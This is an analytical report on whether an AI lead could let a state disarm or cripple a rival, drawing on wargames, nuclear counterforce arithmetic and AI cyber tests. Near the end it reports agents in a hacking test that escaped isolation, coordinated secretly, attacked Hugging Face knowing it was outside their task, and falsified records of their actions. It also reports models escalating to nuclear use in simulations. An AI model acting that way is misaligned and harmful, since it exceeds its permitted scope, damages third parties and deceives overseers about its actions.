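Smith and colleagues used these discussions to list what the US government would need before such a crisis. The list includes a way to trace an AI-enabled attack quickly and analyse the model behind it, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines.

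Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth game were officials, while the third game had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The published findings pool the four games, so it is hard to tell whether officials played differently from analysts.

Nobody played China, and the second turn was scripted, so the players' first decisions could not change what happened next. A live opponent can change the course of a game. In Millennium Challenge, a US military exercise in 2002, the retired general who commanded the enemy side "sank" 16 American warships with missiles and small boats. The organisers then restored the fleet and restricted what he could do.

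A much smaller version of the Robot Insurgency has since happened. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that models taking a cybersecurity test had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to complete the test. The incident makes it easier to believe that AI agents might attack systems without being told to. But OpenAI disclosed what had happened, whereas RAND's players had to guess who was behind the attack.

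### Games about a rival's AI

Another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, more closely reflects the fear of falling behind. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article, summarises six sessions held in 2025. In the scenario, US intelligence learns that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that finds and repairs flaws in software. American spies start to lose access to Chinese networks as the flaws they relied on are repaired. Within a week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and Taiwan's networks fail as a typhoon approaches. The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that Beijing is responsible.

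Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before they lost it, and others suggested stealing the model. Several saw the situation as "use it or lose it", a phrase nuclear strategists apply to missiles that may not survive an enemy's first strike. They were ready to escalate although they knew little about what LING MAO could do, or even how good comparable American models were.

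*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game about a quieter crisis. China has started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and an American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. All the players had the same intelligence reports, so they disagreed because of what they believed about AGI. This partly supports Mueller's argument that beliefs matter more for peace than the actual pace of progress.

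This support is limited because players don't risk a Chinese missile strike when they recommend sabotage in a two-hour game. Real leaders might be more cautious, but they might also be less cautious, since a president could be exhausted, under pressure from allies and worried about an election.

RAND has also used the format for subversion and biological attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, whose authors include Mueller, covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China exploits American anger about AI and jobs, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players thought the propaganda worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. Their explanation is closer to Fearon's account of subversion than to Amodei's, though it is only their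 opinion of an invented campaign.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus generated by AI escapes and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' first priority was better surveillance and early warning of disease. They disagreed about whether AI was a "force multiplier" for biological weapons or changed the threat altogether, a question that laboratory trials have not settled either.

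### Eight futures and five

Other researchers write the whole future out in advance. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report, describe eight outcomes, which they revised after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They sort the eight by who is developing AGI and who gains from it:

| Outcome | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
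|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The grid cannot show which outcome is likely, because the outcome is one of the two things that define each scenario. Pavel and colleagues do not claim that it can. They chose futures for their impact, assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world, and warn that their interviewees, mostly AI experts, may have focused too much on technology. The grid also has no separate category for conquest. It records whether countries gain or lose power, and a country can lose a lot of power without losing its territory.

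The scenarios are useful mainly because they make their assumptions explicit. In the first, democracies do well partly because AGI helps military defence as much as attack. In Cold War 2, the United States and China have roughly equal AGI, and drones and automated cyberweapons make an accidental war around Taiwan more likely. The first future depends on the balance between attack and defence, which neither government controls.

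The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a workshop with the Canadian government in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry attended. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combine five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, which gives 30 combinations. They chose five for the workshop, all set in 2030:

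- AI Stall, in which progress nearly stops but use of AI spreads.
- Precarious Precipice, in which AI is very capable but still short of AGI, and a sudden advance might let one state find and destroy another's mobile nuclear weapons.
- Hypercompetition, in which two or more actors each control a superintelligence.
- Hyperpower, in which only one does.
- Rogue ASI, in which nobody controls it.

CIGI's list addresses the dispute over conquest more directly than RAND's, but it assumes one side's answer. Hypercompetition explicitly assumes that anyone who controls a superintelligence has "effective omnipotence" over anyone who does not, which is the dominance doctrine that Fearon denies. The risk of global tyranny in Hyperpower depends on this assumption, so a reader who rejects it will learn little from the scenario about whether conquest is possible. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it highly unlikely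 that people could control a superintelligence developed in the next few years, but they included the two scenarios because some companies and policymakers are aiming to do so.

Scenarios also become outdated quickly. In Precarious Precipice, AI agents in 2030 complete coding and engineering tasks that would take an expert several hours or days, but the best models could often complete software tasks of that length by late 2026.

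The best defence of such exercises is Thomas Schelling's remark, quoted by Pavel and colleagues, that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. But a detailed story can also make an improbable event seem likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked others about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. A scenario in which AI finds the submarines, blinds the satellites and disables the missiles may likewise seem more probable because of its detail.

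### Language models as leaders

Human players are expensive and can play only a few games, so some researchers use AI models instead. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment. In each game, copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries, choosing among 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack, over 14 turns. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios. All five tended to escalate, even in a scenario that began peacefully, though nuclear attacks were rare. The most violent and erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a chatbot safe and helpful.

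Newer models do not reliably escalate less. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London played GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 games. In 20 of them, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields. All-out nuclear attacks were much rarer. No model surrendered or gave its opponent what it wanted, though some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to concessions, and GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

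The rates depend heavily on the model and the rules. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models made single recommendations rather than competing in a contest, so the results are not directly comparable with Payne's. His 95 per cent figure comes from three models in one game, and could be much lower if the game rewarded compromise more.

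None of these models should be treated as a stand-in for a president. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared more than a hundred national security experts with OpenAI models in a crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models broadly agreed, but differed significantly on individual actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what it did, which suggests that it was not really simulating people. The paper also mentions that when the US military tried replacing human players with computer models in earlier games, play became more "rational" but nuclear use increased. American officials and experts who played crisis games during the Cold War were mostly very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, according to research by the political scientist Reid Pauly.

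The experiments are better evidence about what could happen if governments let AI advise them or act for them in a crisis. Payne's results are a good reason not to let these three models decide on nuclear use, but they provide very little evidence about whether a human government with a large lead in AI would attack.

### Cortés and the atomic monopoly

Strategists can also draw on history, where the wars and their losses were real. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, argued in 2020 that the conquistadors show how a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even when its technology and cunning are only somewhat better than its opponents'. If he is right, an attacker might not need anything like superintelligence.

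But Cortés also lost with the same technology. In the summer of 1520, the Aztecs drove his men out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of them in a single night. He took the city the next year with much the same weapons, thanks largely to smallpox and his local allies. Other Spaniards with similar weapons did much worse. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of his expedition survived to reach Mexico. Writers on AI seldom mention Narváez, but counting only the successful conquerors exaggerates what a lead in technology can do.

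The Aztecs also had no way to attack Spain itself, so the case has no bearing on whether a nuclear-armed victim could deter an attacker.

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is a better comparison, since it involved two great powers. The monopoly did not let the United States dictate events in Europe. In February 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet backing, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States had about 50 bombs by then, but it responded with an airlift. Part of the reason may be that atomic bombs were too destructive to use in most disputes. AI could also be used for spying, sabotage and persuasion, so a lead in it might be easier to exploit than the nuclear monopoly was.

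The US nuclear monopoly also shows how badly a country can misjudge its lead. In September 1949, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. A government that planned a conquest around a two-year lead in AI could make the same mistake. It would be harder to notice than in 1949, when aircraft collected fallout from the Soviet test, because a new AI model leaves no such physical trace.

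### Forecasts without a base rate

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. The political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. That suggests a 75 per cent chance of war between the United States and China. But neither of the two cases since 1945 ended in war, so someone who thinks only cases from the nuclear era are relevant could use the same list to suggest a chance close to zero.

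Conquest of a nuclear-armed state has never happened, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds. The countries that have had nuclear weapons have held them for roughly 500 years in total. If the chance of conquest were r per country per year, and the years were independent, the chance of seeing no conquests in that time would be:

(1 − r)^500

This probability falls below 5 per cent only when r is more than about 0.6 per cent. The record alone therefore cannot rule out a rate of 0.6 per cent, which would mean about one conquest every two decades among today's nine nuclear states. Deterrence theory, rather than the record, gives good reasons to think that the true rate has been far lower. There is no record at all for attackers with superintelligence.

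Strategists cannot rely on expert judgement instead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of political forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and found that, on average, they did little better than chance. Surveys about AI are also sensitive to wording. The 2023 survey found even odds of AI outperforming people at all tasks by 2047, but of AI automating all occupations only by 2116, although the two questions are nearly the same. The trial of novices in a biology laboratory was a rare chance to check forecasts against results, and forecasters had greatly overestimated how many of the AI group would succeed.

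Forecasters can still disagree after long discussion. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at about 0.4 per cent. Months of argument hardly moved either group. Nobody knows whether people who are good at predicting next year's elections are also good at predicting a war with weapons that do not exist yet.

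### Findings that recur

Players in these exercises repeatedly lacked information about a rival's AI or about who was behind an attack. RAND's players could not identify the attacker in Robot Insurgency or Cyber Surprise, and in Societal Warfare they struggled to do so in time. In Two Moonshots they could not tell whether claims about AGI were true. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem among senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who played through a crisis in which criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and they spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. Kreps reached much the same conclusion from the history of the early Cold War.

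The other recurring finding is that people who believe a decisive lead is possible become more willing to take risks to stop a rival from gaining one. This finding appears in Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise and the mathematics of the commitment problem.

This agreement is weaker evidence because the methods are not independent. Most of the games come from one organisation, RAND, and use one format, and RAND researchers write both the scenarios and the reports. The scripts also leave out facts that would identify the attacker, so players predictably complain about not knowing who attacked. How they act without that knowledge is more informative, because the scripts don't determine it.

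None of these methods has shown that a lead in AI would make conquest possible. In each case, the people using the method either assumed the necessary capability or left it out. We could learn more from the games about preventive attack, which depends on human choices as well as technology. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game designed to explore when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI programme. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended, among other things, an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI (CNAS 2026). Such an exercise would be more informative if a second team played China and could retaliate.

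## Could AI disarm a nuclear state?

Fearon and supporters of the dominance doctrine disagree most about whether AI would let an attacker prevent nuclear retaliation. An attacker could try to find and destroy the victim's submarines and mobile missiles, block the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles that survived. It would probably have to do several of these at once, because no single method works against every weapon.

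A counterforce strike is an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Some strategists thought these strikes were becoming easier well before today's AI models existed. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, the political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology was making it harder for countries to hide and protect their nuclear weapons.

Their clearest evidence concerns missile silos, which cannot move. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017 the figure was about 90 per cent, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of their article. Greater accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads. The distance at which an explosion can destroy a silo grows with the cube root of its power, so a missile that lands twice as close needs only an eighth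 of the power. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, estimates that American missiles have roughly doubled their accuracy twice since 1985, so a warhead 1/64 as powerful could now destroy the same silo. Because the smaller warhead would kill far fewer civilians, a leader might be more willing to use it.

A country can still save the missiles in its silos by firing them as soon as it detects an attack. This is dangerous because the warning may be false. A country with well-hidden weapons elsewhere has less need to do it, so the argument about AI is mostly about mobile and hidden weapons. Lieber and Press thought that better sensors were exposing these too, but their evidence for these weapons was weaker. Carr and MacDonald, two MIT scientists, objected that many technologies are improving without starting a new era, and asked for "much stronger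 evidence".

### Finding submarines

Missile submarines have long been the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find because the search area is tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Winter-Levy, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence with Lalwani in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, gives these reasons in their 80,000 Hours interview.

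AI might find submarines by combining signals too weak to be useful separately, such as faint sounds, small disturbances in the earth's magnetic field and slight wakes on the surface. Pimpale expects much of the improvement in detection to come from cheaper satellites. In some conditions, radar can detect a moving submarine's wake from space, and he says the United States will launch the first of a planned group of suitable radar satellites in 2028. Lasers might also detect a submarine up to 200 metres down in clear weather. But a satellite would detect the submarine only briefly, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

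The drones may be the weakest part of this plan. Winter-Levy says most of them can't operate for long or send messages far without giving themselves away, and that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number. The defender can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China also keep their missile submarines fairly close to home, where they can protect them. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries that fear their submarines will become easy to find at sea could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow.

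Winter-Levy cites a forecast by the analyst Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least 20 years. The Cold War is a reason for caution about such forecasts. Experts often described both superpowers' submarines as practically invulnerable, but Press says the United States at times followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, often without the Soviet Union knowing how exposed it was. Winter-Levy attributes this success partly to the noise of Soviet submarines and partly to geography, since they had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. He adds that the tracking never made a disarming strike possible. Press reasonably concludes that no country should stake its safety on the belief that "large tubes of metal will forever remain invisible".

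### Finding mobile missiles

Russia, China and North Korea carry some of their missiles on trucks. In the 1991 Gulf War the US-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, but its sensors and software were far less capable than today's. AI seems well suited to finding mobile missiles. Satellites, aircraft and radio intercepts already produce more data than analysts can look at, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so other countries have plenty of pictures for training a model.

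Striking a mobile launcher quickly matters as much as finding it. A long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive. In that time, a launcher that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. With a missile that arrives in ten minutes, the area shrinks to about 310 square kilometres. Doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area, and Winter-Levy mentions faster driving as one of several cheap countermeasures that do not require advanced AI. An attacker that could watch a launcher continuously and redirect missiles in flight would avoid the problem, but it would have to do so for every launcher.

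An attacker's AI system would also have to tell missile launchers from ordinary trucks. Suppose that a country hides 60 launchers among 100,000 similar vehicles, and the system classifies each vehicle correctly 99 per cent of the time. It will probably find about 59 of the launchers, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless trucks. If better AI cuts the error rate to 0.01 per cent, there will be only about ten false alarms, and the attacker will have a list of about 70 targets, which may be short enough to bomb. The defender might then lengthen the list again by building 500 convincing decoys. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how AI could help an attacker a great deal and how simple decoys could undo much of that gain.

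Geist makes the fullest case that deception will keep up with detection in *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), which Fearon cites on the difficulty of combining sensor data. An attacker must work out which radar echoes, radio signals and photographs come from the same object. With three or more kinds of sensor, no known method is both fast and certain to find the best match. Geist also expects defenders to use AI to confuse attackers further. His "fog-of-war machines" would combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception, according to a review in Insight Turkey.

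Press replies that AI is good at this sort of problem, finding faint patterns in noise, and that it will get harder to fool as it trains on more data. He may be right, since an approximate match could be good enough, but the defender probably has the easier job because only a few of its tricks need to work.

The defender loses much of this advantage if its launchers are not hidden when the attack comes. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime. Most countries also keep only some of their missile submarines at sea. In a surprise attack, the attacker would therefore know where most of the weapons were and would have to search only for a few submarines. Once a crisis began, the launchers would disperse and the search would become much harder. Warning time matters more here than the quality of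 anyone's AI. A country that feared a surprise attack could keep more of its launchers on the move, but this would lead to more accidents and make its rival more nervous.

### Cutting off the order to retaliate

An attacker that could not find every weapon might try to stop anyone from ordering their use. US nuclear command and control has more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch, ground radars, command posts and radio links. AI might help an attacker track the mobile command posts or break into the networks. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to matter here, and the hardest to assess. Even Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to be able to hack early-warning systems outright, though he thinks it could confuse them or make officers doubt what they saw.

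Nuclear command networks are probably among the best-protected networks a state has. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit, and separate systems use different software and radio frequencies. An attacker would have to break in beforehand and remain undetected, perhaps for months. A defender that discovered the intrusion might mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. Fearon suggests disconnecting the systems from outside networks and protecting radio orders with random code tables printed on paper, much like one-time pads. Neither step would help against an officer who had been bribed or deceived.

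Disabling a command system also leaves the weapons it controls intact. Fearon expects any disruption to be temporary, because people would repair the system or find another way to send the order. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before that happened.

How long the disruption must last depends on the weapon. Pimpale estimates that missiles launched from submarines near the victim's coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess a warning and order a reply. Delaying that order by half an hour might give an attacker enough time to destroy missiles in silos and garrisons. It would help little against a hidden submarine, which can wait for weeks before retaliating. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation, and the commander opens it if an attack appears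 to have destroyed the country. Such arrangements give an attacker less reason to target command systems, but they raise concerns about who or what decides to launch.

### Missile defence and Golden Dome

A first strike would not have to destroy every missile if the attacker could shoot down the ones that survived. Press thinks improved defences are making it realistic for the first time to "mop up" a few surviving missiles. He cites a new American naval radar that is 35 times as sensitive as its predecessor.

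The United States can still stop only a few long-range missiles, and Russia has hundreds. Pimpale says the United States has 44 interceptors for such missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming missile, and their failures were independent, it would have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping each one. It would run out of interceptors after 11 missiles, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63 per cent.

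The usual objection to a larger defence is cost. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender can't afford to keep up. AI might make interceptors cheaper than missiles by automating most of the design, testing and paperwork, which make up much of the price of aerospace equipment. If an interceptor cost $100,000, the side with better AI could afford to build more interceptors than its rival could build missiles. Pimpale thinks a superpower's defence budget could then cover about 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

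That is why Golden Dome, a planned US missile shield, has become part of the debate. It would put interceptors in space to hit missiles soon after launch. The United States considered a similar scheme, Brilliant Pebbles, in the 1980s and later dropped it as too expensive. Interceptors in low orbit circle the earth about every 90 minutes, so at any moment nearly all of them are out of range of a particular launch site. If one in 1,000 were in range, a constellation of 100,000 would have 100 interceptors available against a mass launch from one area. Russia or China could fire more missiles than that at once.

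Such a system would require a huge number of rocket launches, and the United States already leads in launch capacity for reasons that have little to do with AI. SpaceX puts most of the world's payload mass into orbit. Once its larger Starship rocket is flying, the United States could have around 99 per cent of global launch capacity, according to notes for a November 2026 podcast by Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress. One of the podcast's topics was whether the United States could use this lead to keep rivals out of space altogether.

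The shield is a long way off. In May 2025 President Trump said Golden Dome would cost $175 billion and be operating before his term ends in January 2029. Winter-Levy puts the cost of a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, at about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. In November 2026 Forethought still described the orbiting interceptors as only planned. The former Forethought researcher Avi Parrack expects the United States to develop the ability to break nuclear deterrence from space but not use it, which may not reassure its adversaries.

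Rivals would have years to respond, because nobody can launch thousands of interceptors secretly. They could jam or hack the satellites, blind them with lasers or attack the launch sites. They could also hide real warheads among cheap decoys, and Winter-Levy suggests they might stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data used to train an AI system. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid missile defences by travelling underwater. Missile defence therefore looks like the least promising route against a large arsenal, although it might stop the handful of missiles left after a first strike on a small one.

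### The odds against 60 weapons

A simple calculation shows why even very good performance may fall short. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country has 60 separate weapons platforms, such as submarines, trucks and silos, and that an attacker destroys each with probability 0.95. If the results are independent, the chance that none survives is:

0.95^60 ≈ 0.05

On average, three survive. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 60, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.8 per cent on each one. The number of platforms makes an enormous difference:

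| Platforms | Chance that none survives, at 95% each | Average number of survivors | Rate needed on each for a 90% chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.5 | 98.95% |
| 60 | 5% | 3 | 99.82% |
| 300 | About 1 in 5 million | 15 | 99.96% |

So AI that was nowhere near good enough to disarm Russia might come fairly close to disarming North Korea. Lieber and Press likewise expect technology to widen the gap between strong nuclear states, which can afford large and varied forces, and weak ones. But a small force can also be hard to destroy. Britain has only four missile submarines, but it always keeps at least one at sea. In peacetime that submarine might be the only hard target an attacker had to find, but it would be very hard to find, and it carries enough warheads to devastate a country.

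Missile defences would improve the attacker's odds. If each surviving platform of the 60 fired one missile, and the defences stopped 90 per cent of missiles, the attacker's chance of escaping without a hit would rise from 5 to 74 per cent. If each survivor fired ten missiles, the chance would rise to only about 14 per cent.

The odds also depend on how much damage the attacker would accept. In the example, there is a 92 per cent chance that no more than five platforms survive. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute over whether that would count as success. Most academic theorists think that even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would do so much harm that destroying the rest hardly matters. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Few leaders seem likely to accept the loss of two cities in peacetime. A leader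 who believed that nuclear war was about to start anyway might accept it, and Fearon considers such a crisis more dangerous than a planned attack.

### One failure that stops everything

The calculation assumes that each weapon fails independently, but one fault could affect all 60. In the extreme case, there is a 95 per cent chance that every weapon fails and a 5 per cent chance that every weapon works. Each weapon still has a 95 per cent chance of failing, and three still work on average, but the chance of no retaliation rises from 5 to 95 per cent.

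The most obvious shared fault is a failure of the command system, because a submarine and a missile truck may both be waiting for the same order. Suppose an attack on that system has a 30 per cent chance of preventing any launch until the attacker has dealt with every platform, and that otherwise the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, as before. The overall chance of no retaliation rises from about 5 to 33 per cent. Without attacking the command system, the attacker would need a success rate of about 98 per cent against each platform to do as well.

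This is a stronger form of the threat than better submarine hunting, and AI's skill with software makes it more plausible. A fault in one class of submarine, or a flaw in software that several types of missile use, could have a similar effect. The Soviet submarines that the US Navy followed shared noisy designs and narrow routes to the ocean.

The defender can reduce the danger by making its forces less alike. Press recommends a mixture of hardened and mobile weapons, so that an attacker has to solve several problems at once. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, suggests preparing many different ways of retaliating, including some that the United States has developed but never deployed. It acknowledges that this could lead to an arms race.

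Shared failures can also ruin an attack. If the same AI system identifies all the mobile launchers, one kind of decoy that fools it could save most of them. The attacker could lose its cities to retaliation if it was wrong about the victim's common weakness or had overlooked one of its own.

### What evidence would settle the question

Experiments could remove some of the uncertainty. A navy could give AI the data from its sensors and measure how often it found the navy's own submarines and how long it could follow them. An army could hide launchers and decoys and ask a separate team to find them. Governments could let friendly hackers attack a copy of their command system, and could fire interceptors at a large group of missiles with decoys the defenders had never seen. Governments probably run some of these tests already.

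They have good reasons not to publish the results. A country that admitted its submarines were easy to find would invite an attack, and one that boasted of finding a rival's submarines would encourage the rival to make them quieter. Press says that nobody outside a few offices in the Pentagon can measure the balance precisely, and that even Russia and China are probably unsure how safe their weapons are. He is more confident that the trend favours the hunters, which may well be true, but the trend alone does not show how far they still have to go.

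Large numbers of new radar satellites, underwater drones or orbiting interceptors would be the best evidence that Pimpale's route was becoming practical, and they would be hard to hide. He estimates that a disarming capability would take two to five years to build once a country had a sufficient lead in AI, and that the United States currently leads China by about seven months. Unless that lead grew, China would have time to catch up. Winter-Levy worries more about a breakthrough in analysing data that a country already collects, because nothing visible would change and the rival might not know that it needed countermeasures.

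Fearon objects that nobody can test a disarming strike, and this would be true even for a government with every secret file. To be 95 per cent confident of a 99.8 per cent success rate against one type of target, an attacker would need roughly 1,500 realistic trials without a failure. Simulated trials would include only the countermeasures the attacker already knew about.

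## Could AI-run cyberattacks cripple a country?

An attacker that could not disarm a nuclear power might instead try to stop the country functioning by shutting down its electricity, water, banks and phones. Mitre lists a decisive cyberattack among AGI's dangers, and asked senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million top programmers. No cyberattack has yet come close to stopping a whole country. Most on record disrupted one company or service for hours or days. AI could change this because it now does work that used to require scarce experts.

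### What AI can already do

On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The network's designers had not planted a way in. In April, the best model had beaten only a small, weakly defended network, in three of ten attempts.

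GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 runs, so money would hardly limit a state.

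The conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack. The researchers also mistakenly let the models start with access to internal systems, though without login details. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he said the test network may be more secure than many real ones. All the runs attacked the same network, so they show that the models are reliable but do not show that they could break into 12 different power companies.

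Another test used real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the challenges in the top category.

Power stations and waterworks also depend on industrial control systems, the computers that operate pumps, valves and switches. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed a simulated attack on such a system, but AISI found that it had got stuck on the ordinary office network it had to get through first. A later version succeeded in three of ten attempts, again with nobody defending the network, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

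The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence about scale, because AI agents working together did things that none of them could have done alone. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for a hacking test and meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

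A state could use this kind of teamwork against many targets at once, but it might find the agents hard to command and might not know what they had attacked in its name. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task. They also worked out how to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the records that METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

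Criminals and perhaps states are already using AI in attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited known kinds of weakness, but worked faster, more persistently and more cheaply. In late November an attack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called it "AI-enabled", and some services were still offline a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. The department still paid pensions and benefits as normal. The government has not said who was responsible or how they used AI.

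### Attacks on states so far

Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine provide the best record of what a capable state has achieved by hacking an enemy. In December 2015, hackers who had spent months inside the networks of three regional power companies cut off the electricity at about 30 substations. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within six hours. A year later, hackers blacked out part of Kyiv. Investigators have since concluded that the hackers also tried and failed to damage equipment.

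| Attack on Ukraine | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Regional power companies, December 2015 | Electricity for about 225,000 customers | 1 to 6 hours |
| Substation near Kyiv, December 2016 | About a fifth of the city's electricity | About an hour |
| Viasat satellite network, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Weeks for some users, who needed new modems |
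| Kyivstar phone company, December 2023 | Service for about 24 million mobile customers | Several days, with full service back after about a week |
| Heating company in Lviv, January 2024 | Heat for more than 600 blocks of flats | Nearly two days |

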